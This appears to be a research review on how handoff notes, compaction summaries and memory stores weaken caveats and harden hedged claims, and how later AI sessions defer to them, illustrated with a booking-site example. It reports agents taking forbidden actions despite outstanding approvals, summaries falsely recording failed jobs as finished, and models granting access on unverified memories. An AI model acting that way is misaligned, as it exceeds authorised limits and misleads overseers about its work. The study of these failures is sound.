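"Weakened" covers both blockers that became caveats and blockers that lost essential details. Under repeated compression, 73.6% of the notes lost the information about what was missing, which means much of the 97.2% is ordinary omission. The repeatedly compressed notes were more degraded than the notes that left the approval to the next agent, yet they led to about half as many forbidden actions. Perhaps agents are more likely to read a note as permission to proceed when it leaves the problem to someone later than when it barely mentions the problem.

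The repair tests show more clearly that a caveat can be mentioned without having much effect. With unrepaired notes, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Adding the missing information reduced this only to 73.4%, while adding the stop label alone reduced it to zero. The executor mostly carried on when the notes listed an approval as outstanding, but stopped when they marked this as a reason to stop.

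In a further test, Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 notes, most of them damaged, to two executors. Restoring all four fields raised the share of executors that recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2% and cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero.

For the booking site, this suggests that writing "time zones unconfirmed" in the summary might not be enough. "Don't build anything that depends on lesson times until the teacher confirms the time zones" also specifies which work has to wait.

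### Why a correct action can hide a damaged note

Sun and colleagues also left the 64 notes unchanged and changed the executor's instructions instead. When they told the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes still had a weakened blocker. Someone who looked only at the final actions would conclude that the handoffs were working, when the executor's check was compensating for the weakened notes. The next session might receive the same note without that instruction.

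An action can also be correct because no case has yet come up where the missing caveat matters. If all the teacher's customers live in Madrid for the first six months, every reminder goes out on time and every missed-lesson fee is right. But the note is still incomplete, and more and more code depends on it.

### How far the handoff results carry over

The forbidden-action rates are hard to apply to ordinary work because the executor was told to treat the note as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking. Once a note had turned a blocker into a caveat, an executor that went ahead was close to following its instructions. A model with more freedom to question the note might take forbidden actions less often.

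The notes were already written when the executor received them, so those instructions didn't cause the damage to the notes. But the damage does depend on how Sun and colleagues had them written. Many of the conditions introduced a deadline, an existing plan or repeated assurances that the risk was low. These pressures are realistic, but not every handoff has them. The "repeated" compression was also simulated, because one response produced both the sequence of stages and the final note.

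A smaller comparison tested two milder procedures. A light summary weakened 25% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions, while a "normal handoff" weakened all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of episodes. Each figure comes from 48 episodes, and the procedures differed in several ways, so it's hard to tell why the normal handoff did so much worse.

Besides adding sentences, the repairs changed status fields in the note and sometimes replaced its recommended action, so a caveat added only in plain prose might have less effect. Results also varied widely between models. Across all conditions in the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while one configuration of DeepSeek V4 Pro chose one in 58.3% of episodes.

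*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) reports a similar problem on a standard benchmark of app-based tasks, using the summariser from OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. In one task, a user asks the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary lists the next step as sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sends every title it found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The user's original message was still in the agent's context, because the setup never compressed it, but the agent followed the simpler instruction in the summary.

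Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the action followed a specific entry in the summary, and in 15 that entry had changed the task's meaning. The same model wrote the summaries and did the work, so it might have misread some of these tasks anyway. But removing entries that had no source in the earlier results made the agents succeed more consistently, which suggests that the entries caused some of the failures.

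Constraints can lose their force even without a summary. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with firm constraints, then pushed them over several turns with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". The full brief stayed in context. When asked, the models could restate the constraints almost perfectly, but their proposals often departed from them.

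The share of runs in which a model stretched or broke a constraint despite restating it correctly depends heavily on who is judging. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the cases Opus flagged were stretches, not clear violations. Human raters found clear violations in 36.6% of the runs with pressure, compared with 7.7% of the runs where the model wrote a single proposal.

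The requests for reminders and billing on the booking site are like "Add one more component". Both require the model to extend the design, and neither gives it a reason to revisit the question of time zones.

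## How hedged remarks are rewritten as facts and acted on

Besides dropping a caveat, a handoff note can restate a doubtful remark as fact. If the music teacher had said, "I think all my students are in Madrid, but I'd have to check," and a memory store had recorded "All students are in Madrid," a later model would have no reason to check with her.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) traces statements like this from storage to the decisions models base on them. Kwon is an independent researcher working alone, and the experiments use small sets of invented scenarios, so the exact rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The comparisons between wordings of the same claim are more informative. Most of them cover five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The last three were already old when the study came out.

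### What memory products write down

Two of the products Kwon tested, mem0 and LangMem, are memory stores that use a language model to write their entries. For comparison, Kwon used a third store that saved each message word for word with a label for the speaker.

Kwon gave the products five differently worded casual remarks that a fictional employee, Alice, had become an administrator. One remark mentioned it between a comment about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye, and from that mem0 recorded "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Both products turned all five remarks into flat statements with no sign of who had made them, which the word-for-word store never did.

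This is weaker evidence about hedges than it first appears. Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but the five wordings in the paper's appendix are casual rather than tentative, and none contains a word like "probably" or "apparently". The products mainly removed the context that somebody had mentioned the news in passing. The scoring also favored the word-for-word store, because a speaker label was enough for a record to count as attributed. Kwon then tried four models inside mem0, again with five wordings each, and every model stored a flat claim in four or five of the five cases. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, but this test has the same limitation.

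Two other tests used real hedges. The first involved Zep, a store that keeps facts in a graph and tries to reconcile new information with old. Zep recorded an unhedged fact in none of the 12 cases where the remark said someone was "probably an admin", but in 11 of the 12 where it began "rumor has it". It also removed the attribution in all 12 cases where the remark named a source. Zep keeps the original message, including the hedge, but a later model may see only the unhedged version.

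*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports the second test, which ran mem0 on ten pieces of hedged hearsay. Mem0 stored eight of them, and an automatic checker flagged five of the eight. The checker compares each record with its source and looks for missing hedges, attributions, dates and similar details. About one in four of its flags on real output is a false alarm, and it misses hedges that aren't in its word lists, so five of eight is only a rough figure. In one stored record, "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" became a statement that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". The record no longer said this was a rumour, and it included a date that nobody had mentioned.

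The hedge seems to disappear when the model rewrites the remark, not when software later searches the store. Memory stores usually search by converting each sentence into a list of numbers and looking for similar lists. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon found that a simple classifier could use these numbers to distinguish hedged from flat versions of a claim perfectly. But hedging has little effect on the similarity scores used in search. "Alice is probably an admin" scored about as close to the flat claim as a confident paraphrase did, so a store that held both the hedged and flat versions might return either one.

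### How common this is in other rewriting

How often hedges disappear depends a lot on the material. For *FACTWASH*, Kwon had a model extract memories from Enron's business emails and labelled a sample by hand. Of the 29 bad memories in the sample, only two had lost a hedge or similar qualification, while the other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. One of those described two people as working together in logistics, when the sender of the email had only asked them whether logistics could build a report. Of 20 bad memories from conversations constructed to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a qualification.

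Kwon did all the labelling, and on a second pass over 40 items chose the same label only 70% of the time, but the difference is too large for label noise alone to explain easily. Nobody has done the same count for coding projects, which contain many remarks like "this should be fine for now" but also a lot of factual talk with no hedge to lose.

A separate group, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), provides better evidence on rewriting in general. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, they had five models rewrite single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. Another model then compared each original with its rewrite, without labels showing which was which, and judged whether one expressed more certainty.

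Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of scientific findings, depending on the model. This is a high rate, because paraphrasing gives a model little reason to change the tone. Rewriting the findings as newspaper copy raised the rate to about 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and a version of Gemini 3.1. The lowest rate was 12.5%, for GPT-5.4-nano simplifying radiology sentences for patients. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

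Belem and colleagues also checked the judging model against 129 people. The people agreed only weakly about which text was more certain, and the model's judgments were closer to their average than a typical person's were. Small changes in the rates therefore mean little, but the overall lean towards certainty is hard to attribute to errors by the judging model.

Summaries of research can also broaden a claim without removing the hedge. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* covers 4,900 summaries by ten models. A summary counted as broader than its source if, for example, a finding about the patients in one trial became a present-tense claim about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened claims in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in models' summaries of medical articles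 as in expert-written summaries of the same articles. Many of the broadened claims still contained words like "may" or "suggests".

That study tested models from early 2025 or before. Claude models did well in it, but in the later study Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that most often changed the certainty of claims when rewriting news. The two studies measured different things, but it would be unwise to assume that any one company's models avoid the problem.

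Models also seem to trust confident wording too readily. *Generalization Bias* found that models overuse broad, unqualified claims, and *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that they do so because they overestimate how credible such claims are. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, at least in some fields, one model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when working from the abstract than from the discussion. An abstract resembles a handoff note in giving the result with less of the surrounding doubt.

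### When the remark was true at the time

Flat records can cause trouble even if nobody was wrong. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon built longer conversations in which Alice becomes an administrator early on, before the talk moves to other things. In one version, somebody mentions later in the same session that she has lost the role. Both mem0 and LangMem updated their records, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly granted none of 16 access requests.

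In the other version, Alice lost the role in a session missing from the store. The records still listed her as an administrator, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem.

A memory store can't record a correction it never receives, so a carefully hedged record would also have been out of date, but it might have given the agent a reason to check. Mem0's record included an approximate date, so Kwon isn't quite right that the stored fact has no trace of its age. LangMem's record contained "last week", which is worse than no date after a few months.

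This could easily happen with the booking site. If the teacher mentions her first student in Lisbon in a chat about invoices, and that chat is saved to a different store or to none, the line about Madrid will stay unchanged.

### What models respond to when they read a claim

Kwon next left out the memory products and put differently worded versions of the same claim directly into the prompt. In this access-control task, a model decides whether Alice may use various resources. The four clearance levels are viewer, editor, administrator and owner. The model can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it can't reliably determine her clearance. Alice is a viewer, but the memory describes her as an administrator, and the model has no other evidence of her clearance.

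A model that fully accepts the memory will wrongly grant requests that need editor or administrator clearance but will still refuse those that need an owner. That produces a wrong-grant rate of 81% on this test's mix of requests, so a model that reaches this ceiling has followed the memory completely.

| Wording of the claim that Alice is an administrator | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
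|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Falsely credited to the official system | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The source of a flat claim made almost no difference. The one clear exception was Haiku, which was more cautious when the claim came from "a user". Adding a hedge usually made a large difference, especially for the two Claude models. Kwon concludes that the models respond to how confident the wording is and largely ignore where the claim came from.

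The top row is weak grounds for criticizing the models, as Kwon partly accepts. In many real systems, granting access according to a stored clearance is the intended policy, and here the clearance was the only information available. The more useful finding is that two or three words determined the outcome. A memory store that removes those words can change what the next model does, even though the claim itself is the same.

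"Reportedly" is the odd case. People use it to show that they can't vouch for a claim, but four of the five models treated such claims as plain fact. Kwon tried nine such expressions on three models and found no consistent pattern. With "I heard", for example, Sonnet made no wrong grants, while Llama reached the ceiling for that test. A writer therefore can't count on these words to convey doubt to the next session, even if the summary keeps them.

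Kwon also read the explanations that three models gave for granting access based on a claim hedged with "reportedly". GPT-4o-mini and Llama didn't address the word in any of their 19 grants, and sometimes repeated the claim without it. Sonnet raised the problem in 18 of 19, noting for example that the clearance came from memory and not from a verified source, but still granted access. In the office experiment by Sun and colleagues, a model similarly acknowledged the missing approval and still asked to send the document. Kwon's explanations were sorted by keyword search, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o-mini and Llama overlooked the doubt or gave it no weight.

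To check whether a general tendency to approve requests could explain the whole pattern, Kwon reversed the set-up for three of the models, so that Alice really was an administrator but the memory listed her as a viewer. When this claim was unhedged, all three wrongly denied every legitimate request. When it was hedged with "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama escalated instead and made no wrong denials, while GPT-4o-mini still denied every request. So the models were following the memory, whether it led them to approve or deny requests.

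Results were less consistent in a second task, where models approved or refused expenses using a budget figure that was too high. When the figure was stated without a hedge, its source again made no difference, and every model wrongly approved 38% of requests, the maximum possible. Adding "probably around" reduced Sonnet's rate only to 33% and didn't change GPT-4o-mini's or Qwen's. Perhaps a rough budget is still a reasonable basis for approving an expense, whereas a person either has a clearance or doesn't. Describing the figure as "never reconciled" reduced every model's rate to 5% or less.

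Newer models may handle hedges better. GPT-5.4 made no wrong grants when the memory used "probably", "may" or "might", and its rate of wrong grants averaged 5% across three kinds of hearsay. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini also made none with those words, but its rate averaged 41% on hearsay, close to that of the older models. People often use smaller models for routine work such as reading from a memory store, so the problem could last longer in that work than in work done by the best models.

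### Why a wrong memory can be worse than no memory

A model with no memory of Alice's clearance would presumably have had to ask. A companion paper, *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026), tests this comparison directly with simple sums.

In one example, someone buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each. A false remark gives the pen subtotal as $27, so the model calculates a total of $55 instead of $46. A new session then starts with only a short note from the first one, and the user points out that the pen subtotal is wrong.

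The model can redo the sum only if the note contains the prices and quantities. Correcting a mistake in the calculation requires those figures, and the model can't recover them from a note that contains only "the total is $55", because many different lists of items could have produced that total.

Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 recovered the right answer in 99% to 100% of cases when the note kept the items, and in none when it kept only the total. Padding the total-only notes with filler made no difference, so their length didn't cause the failures.

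Kwon acknowledges that this part of the result follows almost from logic alone. It is less obvious that the note would also change what the two models did when they couldn't recover the answer. With an empty note, both declined to answer every time. With the wrong total in the note, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%, and Grok's wrong answer was always the old total. Kwon then extended the comparison to eight models. None did better with the wrong total than with an empty note, and four did worse. The other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined in both conditions.

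But those four declined only because they had the option. When Kwon required them to fill in a numeric field, they entered the old total in 72% to 100% of cases. When the note was empty, they sometimes entered a number, but never the old total. Many tools that agents use have required fields like this. A random wrong number might stand out later, but the inherited one will be consistent with everything else that earlier sessions built on it.

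Results were similar for actions on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Models had to process a product exchange from a note that lacked the customer's request. GPT-5.4 always passed the case to a human when it had that option. Without that option, it made the wrong exchange 79% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model that mostly refused. The claim that a wrong memory is worse than an empty one did not clearly hold on this benchmark, because some of the weaker models took wrong actions even from an empty note.

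The equivalent of the prices and quantities in a handoff note is whatever the decision was based on, such as the booking model's assumption that all the customers were in one time zone.

### Labels and warnings

The obvious remedy is to label doubtful records. Kwon tested this in *Manufactured Confidence* by adding a note that the record was unverified, first to a plain claim in the prompt and then to records that mem0 had written. A third test used a correct memory, where the right response was simply to decide.

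| Effect of an "unverified" label | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong grants, plain claim (77% without the label) | 18% | 33% | 77% | 77% | 71% |
| Wrong grants, mem0 record (72% without the label) | 52% | 46% | 32% | 34% | 28% |
| Needless escalations, correct memory (0% without the label) | 42% | 74% | 14% | 0% | 19% |

The label's effect varied widely between models and between tests. Sonnet responded best in the first test and worst in the second. The label had no effect on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen in the first test but cut their wrong grants by more than half in the second.

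Kwon's explanation is that a label sits beside the claim and leaves it as confidently worded as before, so a model can ignore the label. A tentative sentence such as "Alice is probably an admin" puts the doubt into the claim itself. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the results. "Recorded but never verified" is close to a label, yet it stopped nearly all wrong grants in the earlier test. In the budget task, GPT-4o-mini ignored the label that the figure "was never reconciled", but it made no wrong approvals in another test with almost the same words. Small details of wording or layout seem to matter, but nobody has yet worked out how.

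Kwon also tried a stronger warning, which described the record as unreliable and told the model to escalate any decision that depended on it. This reduced wrong grants to zero on all five models, but every model also escalated every request when the memory was correct. The models were following the instruction, so the result doesn't show that they can tell a good memory from a bad one. A project run this way would stop whenever a decision depended on an inherited fact.

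### A second place to look

The models did much better when they could check the memory. Kwon gave three of them the false memory, an official staff directory, and an instruction to verify the memory against the directory. All three made the right decision on every request, with no needless escalations. They did the same when the prompt presented the memory as fact, which suggests that the directory mattered more than the warning.

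Kwon built the directory to be always right. A real one might be out of date, or its information might come from the same remark. The second source also has to cover the point in doubt. On the booking site, that source would be the teacher, not the code.

### Keeping the hedge in the first place

The remaining option is to change what the store records. Kwon started with a typical instruction to extract "durable facts" that "a later agent can rely on". This wording could easily encourage a model to restate a rumour as fact. Kwon then revised the instruction, telling the model to keep any hedge, attribution or sign of when the remark was made, and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled one.

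When the information was hedged hearsay, the revised prompt cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. The model still recorded the information in all five test cases. It also left confident statements unchanged, so the agent still acted on them readily. This is the most promising of the remedies, since it takes little effort and doesn't make every memory look doubtful. However, the test was small and covered a prompt rather than a finished product, and some hedges still disappeared. The prompt also doesn't help against someone who plants a false memory, because a lie stated confidently contains no hedge to preserve.

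In Kwon's tests, storing remarks word for word protected only Sonnet, which escalated instead of granting access. The other four models made as many wrong grants as they did with mem0. The remarks were casual and not openly doubtful, so their wording gave the models little reason to hesitate.

Other studies give more support for using a specific instruction than a general one. Belem and colleagues found that prompts could reduce changes in certainty but not eliminate them. In *Generalization Bias*, a prompt that told models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of an overly broad conclusion. Telling a model to be accurate may not help if it doesn't treat a missing qualifier as an inaccuracy.

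The two studies disagree about another simple fix, making the model's output less random. In the 2025 study, a temperature setting of zero, which has the model pick the most likely word each time, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that picking the most likely word increased distortion, mostly towards greater certainty. Their study used different models and measured certainty instead of breadth, so both results could be right, but neither is a safe basis for choosing a setting.

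### Whether a preserved hedge survives the next summary

A hedge saved in the store may still disappear when a later model shortens the record. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested whether the hedge's form makes a difference. Each of 60 claims had two versions with the same content. One gave the source and degree of certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other gave them in labelled fields, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then had to compress eight notes into a total of 25 or 12 words.

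Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3% of cases with the labelled fields and 14.4% with the brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%, respectively. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before testing them, and got almost the same gap on Haiku. Adding filler to the bracketed version didn't help on either model. Spelling out the doubt in full sentences ("This came from sales. It is unconfirmed.") did about as well as the labels, as far as the test could detect.

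These length limits are far tighter than those of most handoff notes, and Kwon doesn't claim much of an effect at looser ones. The fields also worked badly when two sources disagreed, because both had to share one slot. An earlier version of the experiment, with ten claims, found no clear effect and led Kwon to conclude wrongly that the result depended on the model family. Several tests in *Manufactured Confidence* are about that small.

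Together, the two papers suggest that the format that best survives compression may not be the one that best changes a decision. A line reading "CERTAINTY: rumor" under an unhedged claim looks a lot like the "unverified" label that several models ignored. No experiment here tested both steps together. Full sentences might be a reasonable compromise, since they survived compression about as well and put the doubt into ordinary prose.

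### Checking records as the store writes them

A store could also have a model compare each new record with the conversation before saving it, but the model can miss many misleading records. For *FACTWASH*, Kwon asked two models whether each record would mislead a later reader. Of 20 records that Kwon had judged misleading, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught six and Claude Sonnet 5 caught ten. When they missed one, they often explained that the record captured the "core fact". These records did keep the claim, but they left out the doubt. The word-list checker caught 19 of the 20. On a set written with deliberately unfamiliar phrasing, it caught only 58% of the misleading records, while Haiku caught 92%.

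*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a larger test of 391 records. The conversation didn't support, or contradicted, 78 of them. A Qwen model checked each record against its cited passages and approved 84.6% of those 78. Giving the model more of the conversation and a stricter procedure reduced this to 76.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model approved about 90% of the good records, so a record that passed was only slightly more trustworthy than an unchecked one.

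## Why the next session defers to choices it inherits

After reading "times are stored as local time" in the note on the booking site, the model in session two could still have asked the teacher where her students live, but it went straight on to the reminders. There are several possible explanations, and some of them don't count against the model.

### Reasonable trust and deference

A session may be right to keep an inherited choice when it has no evidence against it. In session two, nothing in the model's context suggested that any student lived outside Madrid. The code matched the note, and the teacher had asked for reminders, not a review of the database. A human developer who joined the project that day would probably have kept the choice too.

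*Deference* means following a choice because somebody already made it, without weighing the reasons for it. It can look just like reasonable trust, since the model builds on the choice in both cases.

Researchers could test for deference by giving two copies of a model the same code, the same facts about the students and the same two options, local time and UTC, and telling only one copy that an earlier session had chosen local time. If that copy chose local time more often, the difference would measure its deference. Some of that deference might still be sensible, because the earlier session could have known something that the note leaves out.

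No published study seems to have done this with decisions that a summary carries from one session to the next. The closest studies cover outdated facts in a memory, answers given earlier in the same conversation, and records of past tasks. They bear on four possible causes, each of which should respond to a different change:

| Possible cause | What should help, if this is the cause |
|---|---|
| The note gives no evidence with which to reopen the choice | Supplying the evidence |
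| The resuming prompt tells the model to continue | Changing the prompt |
| Training favours agreeing with the context and going ahead without asking | Training the model differently |
| Models stand by answers shown as their own | Presenting the choice as someone else's |

### When the note gives the model nothing to go on

A model can weigh a choice against its reasons only if it can see those reasons. Min and Chen traced the failing action to a summary entry in 29 failed runs. Earlier results supported only four of those entries, contradicted three, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22. The summaries presented all of them alike, so the agent couldn't tell what the earlier session had found from what the summariser had inferred.

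*Manufactured Confidence* describes the same problem in agents that work through several steps. Kwon found that in all five models tested, one wrong memory could carry through every later step, by which time the source of the claim was gone.

*Slipstream* (2026) gives two examples where the agent's next action looks sensible if you read only the summary. In one, an agent had finished editing a file called a.py and was supposed to leave b.py alone. It followed the summary's instruction to remove a function "from everywhere", and the tests failed. In the other, an agent had three candidate answers and had partly checked the right one, Tom. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification. The agent investigated Declan next and never went back to Tom.

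*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) points out that a writer leaves out observations because it doesn't know they matter, and the next agent then can't compare them with its own. Suppose the teacher had mentioned in session one that a former student had moved to Lisbon. The model would have had no obvious reason to include that in a summary of work on a booking site. If a Portuguese phone number turned up in the customer list in a later session, the model working from that summary would have nothing to connect it with.

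Agents can often look things up in the project's files, but a summary may make them less likely to. *CliffCompaction* (2026) compared several compaction methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using the model Kimi K2.7. With its full history available, the agent reread files 10.9 times per task on average. Three methods that discard old results and leave a visible gap raised that average by 3.8 to 5. Ordinary summarising raised it by only 2.35, and was the only method that led the agent to open fewer new files. The paper attributes this to the agent accepting a plausible paraphrase instead of returning to the source.

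That could be right, but a good summary should save some rereading, so fewer rereads aren't necessarily a fault. The result also covers only one model and one benchmark, though it fits Salle and colleagues' finding that saving the full history to a file didn't consistently improve scores over an ordinary summary.

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) reports a similar case at a small Japanese calligraphy business that uses about a dozen AI agents. Each agent loaded a file of notes at the start of every session. During the session in which the business emptied one of these files, the agent repeated an outdated line from it as fact three times, and each time only a check of the original source corrected the error. The report suggests that loading a confidently worded line every session leads the agent to treat the answer as settled and not search for it. The report acknowledges that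 it did not test this in a controlled way.

### A false report that a job had finished

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (Tamba, 2026) documents a case in Claude Code where some commands timed out after printing part of their output. The compaction summaries recorded this partial output as confirmed results, and later sessions accepted the false results without checking them, even across versions of the model.

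According to a blog post about the paper, also titled *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, the summary could report that two rounds of a job had completed successfully when the output file contained 11 errors and no successful entries. In one instance, a session running Claude Opus 4.6 inherited a false confirmation from a session running Opus 4.7. The post reports four instances in 48 hours of work, which shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

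Opening the output file would have exposed the mistake, but the later sessions had little reason to look because the summary described the work as done. Most people would believe a colleague who plainly said a job had finished, so it's hard to say how much of this was deference rather than ordinary trust in a bad report.

### When current information contradicts the memory

If models deferred to inherited choices only because they lacked evidence, they would drop an outdated claim as soon as they saw better information. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this in *The Memory Trust Gap*, using four small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They wrote 300 scenarios, each with three possible actions, and counted how often the model chose the action that matched an outdated memory.

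In half the scenarios, the task required a stored fact, such as the user's usual airline, and the models had no other source for it. When that fact was out of date, the models acted on it in 92% to 100% of cases. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but the models could not detect that the fact had changed, so this half of the study mostly shows that models use the information they have.

The other half also gave the model the current value. For example, a calendar might show a meeting in Room B while the memory put it in Room A. Hu and Ramachandran then made the outdated note more plausible in stages, for instance by dating it later than the calendar entry. The table shows how often each model followed the note:

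| Model size (parameters) | Plain note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (most plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

The three larger models ignored a plain outdated note, so they didn't defer to everything in memory. They relied on cues about which source was reliable, and those cues could mislead them.

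Hu and Ramachandran also varied four features of the note separately. Giving the note a later date had the biggest effect on the two largest models, raising their use of the outdated value by 52 and 56 percentage points, and a difference of one day was enough. Removing a heading that identified the text as notes raised use of the outdated value by 23 to 39 points, depending on the model. Crediting the note to an official source raised it by only 11 to 14 points. Placing the note first made the smallest model more likely to follow it and the two largest less likely.

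The larger models' mistake is understandable, since believing the newer of two conflicting records is often sensible. But this habit can mislead a model reading handoff notes, because a compaction summary is usually newer than the work it describes. If today's summary repeats a guess from last month, the guess may look up to date. Hu and Ramachandran didn't test this; their scenarios used short facts in a fixed prompt.

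### When nobody says that anything has changed

In those scenarios, two sources gave different answers to the same question. In real projects, the contradiction is often less direct. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and then, months later, asks for help recovering from a broken leg without mentioning that they have stopped cycling.

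The STALE benchmark contains 400 scenarios like this, set in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, the new remark concerns the same thing as the old one, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up a new apartment in Portland. In others, like the broken leg, the change has a knock-on effect on something else. Chao and colleagues asked three kinds of question about each scenario:

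- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds: does the user still cycle to work?
- A loaded question takes the old fact for granted: since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- An open request mentions neither fact but depends on the new one: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

These are some of the results. The first figure in each pair is for changes to the same thing, and the second is for knock-on changes.

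| Model | Direct question | Loaded question | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, usually identified a fact as out of date when asked about it directly. It still accepted the fact when answering most questions that assumed it was true.

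The booking site has both features that made STALE harder. News of a student in Lisbon is a knock-on change, because it concerns a customer but undermines a decision about the database. The request for a missed-lesson fee works like a loaded question, because it presupposes that the stored start times are right. No one is likely to ask the model directly whether all the students still share a time zone.

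The loaded questions may exaggerate the problem a little. "Since the user rides a bike every day" is itself a recent statement, and a model might infer from it that the leg has healed. In that case the model was relying on the latest message, not the old memory. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B also scored much lower on open requests, which don't mention the old fact at all, than on direct questions.

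Retrieving the new information wasn't enough either. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory products they tested, running on GPT-4o-mini. The updated evidence was among the retrieved entries for 77.5% of direct and loaded questions. Even then, the system got 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the loaded ones wrong. LightMem had rarely marked the old entries as needing an update, so the old facts remained alongside the new ones and the model had to choose between them when it answered.

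### When the prompt tells the model to continue

Along with the note, a receiving session may get instructions on how to treat it, such as Codex's preamble about building on earlier work. The best evidence that such instructions matter comes from the office experiment by Sun and colleagues. Telling the executor to check for authorisation almost eliminated forbidden actions, with the notes unchanged. However, the experiment's original instructions were unusually strong, and a milder instruction to build on existing work might have much less influence.

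A tool can also encourage deference through the way it organises a project. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) describes a system for passing work between different coding agents that treats messages as "evidence" and decisions as "durable knowledge". A new agent starts with short files covering the handoff, current state, decisions and tasks, and doesn't read the full log by default. The system stores a rationale and sources with each decision, which gives the agent more information than a bare summary would. But a tentative choice like "local time for now" may still look settled once it is filed as durable knowledge.

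Some developers have tried the opposite approach. According to Min and Chen, the agent Hermes puts a notice above every summary telling the model to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions". The notice might stop an agent from carrying out an outdated next step, but it's less clear that it would help with an inherited premise, because a model can treat "times are stored as local time" as background and still build on it.

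General advice about what to trust may not help much. Hu and Ramachandran's instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings it made models rely more on the outdated value. Marking the current entry as authoritative worked better for the two larger models. Sun and colleagues' instruction may have worked because it specified what to check before acting.

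### Going ahead without asking

A model may also carry on because it tends to fill gaps in a request instead of asking about them. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this within single conversations by giving models a task either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Performance was about 30% lower when the instructions came in pieces, according to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), which disputes their interpretation.

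Laban and colleagues found that the models tried to answer the whole problem before they had enough information and then relied too heavily on those earlier, incorrect attempts, which made their answers longer. Results were worse in conversations where the model first attempted an answer earlier. The researchers suspect that a premature answer introduces wrong assumptions that conflict with what the user says later.

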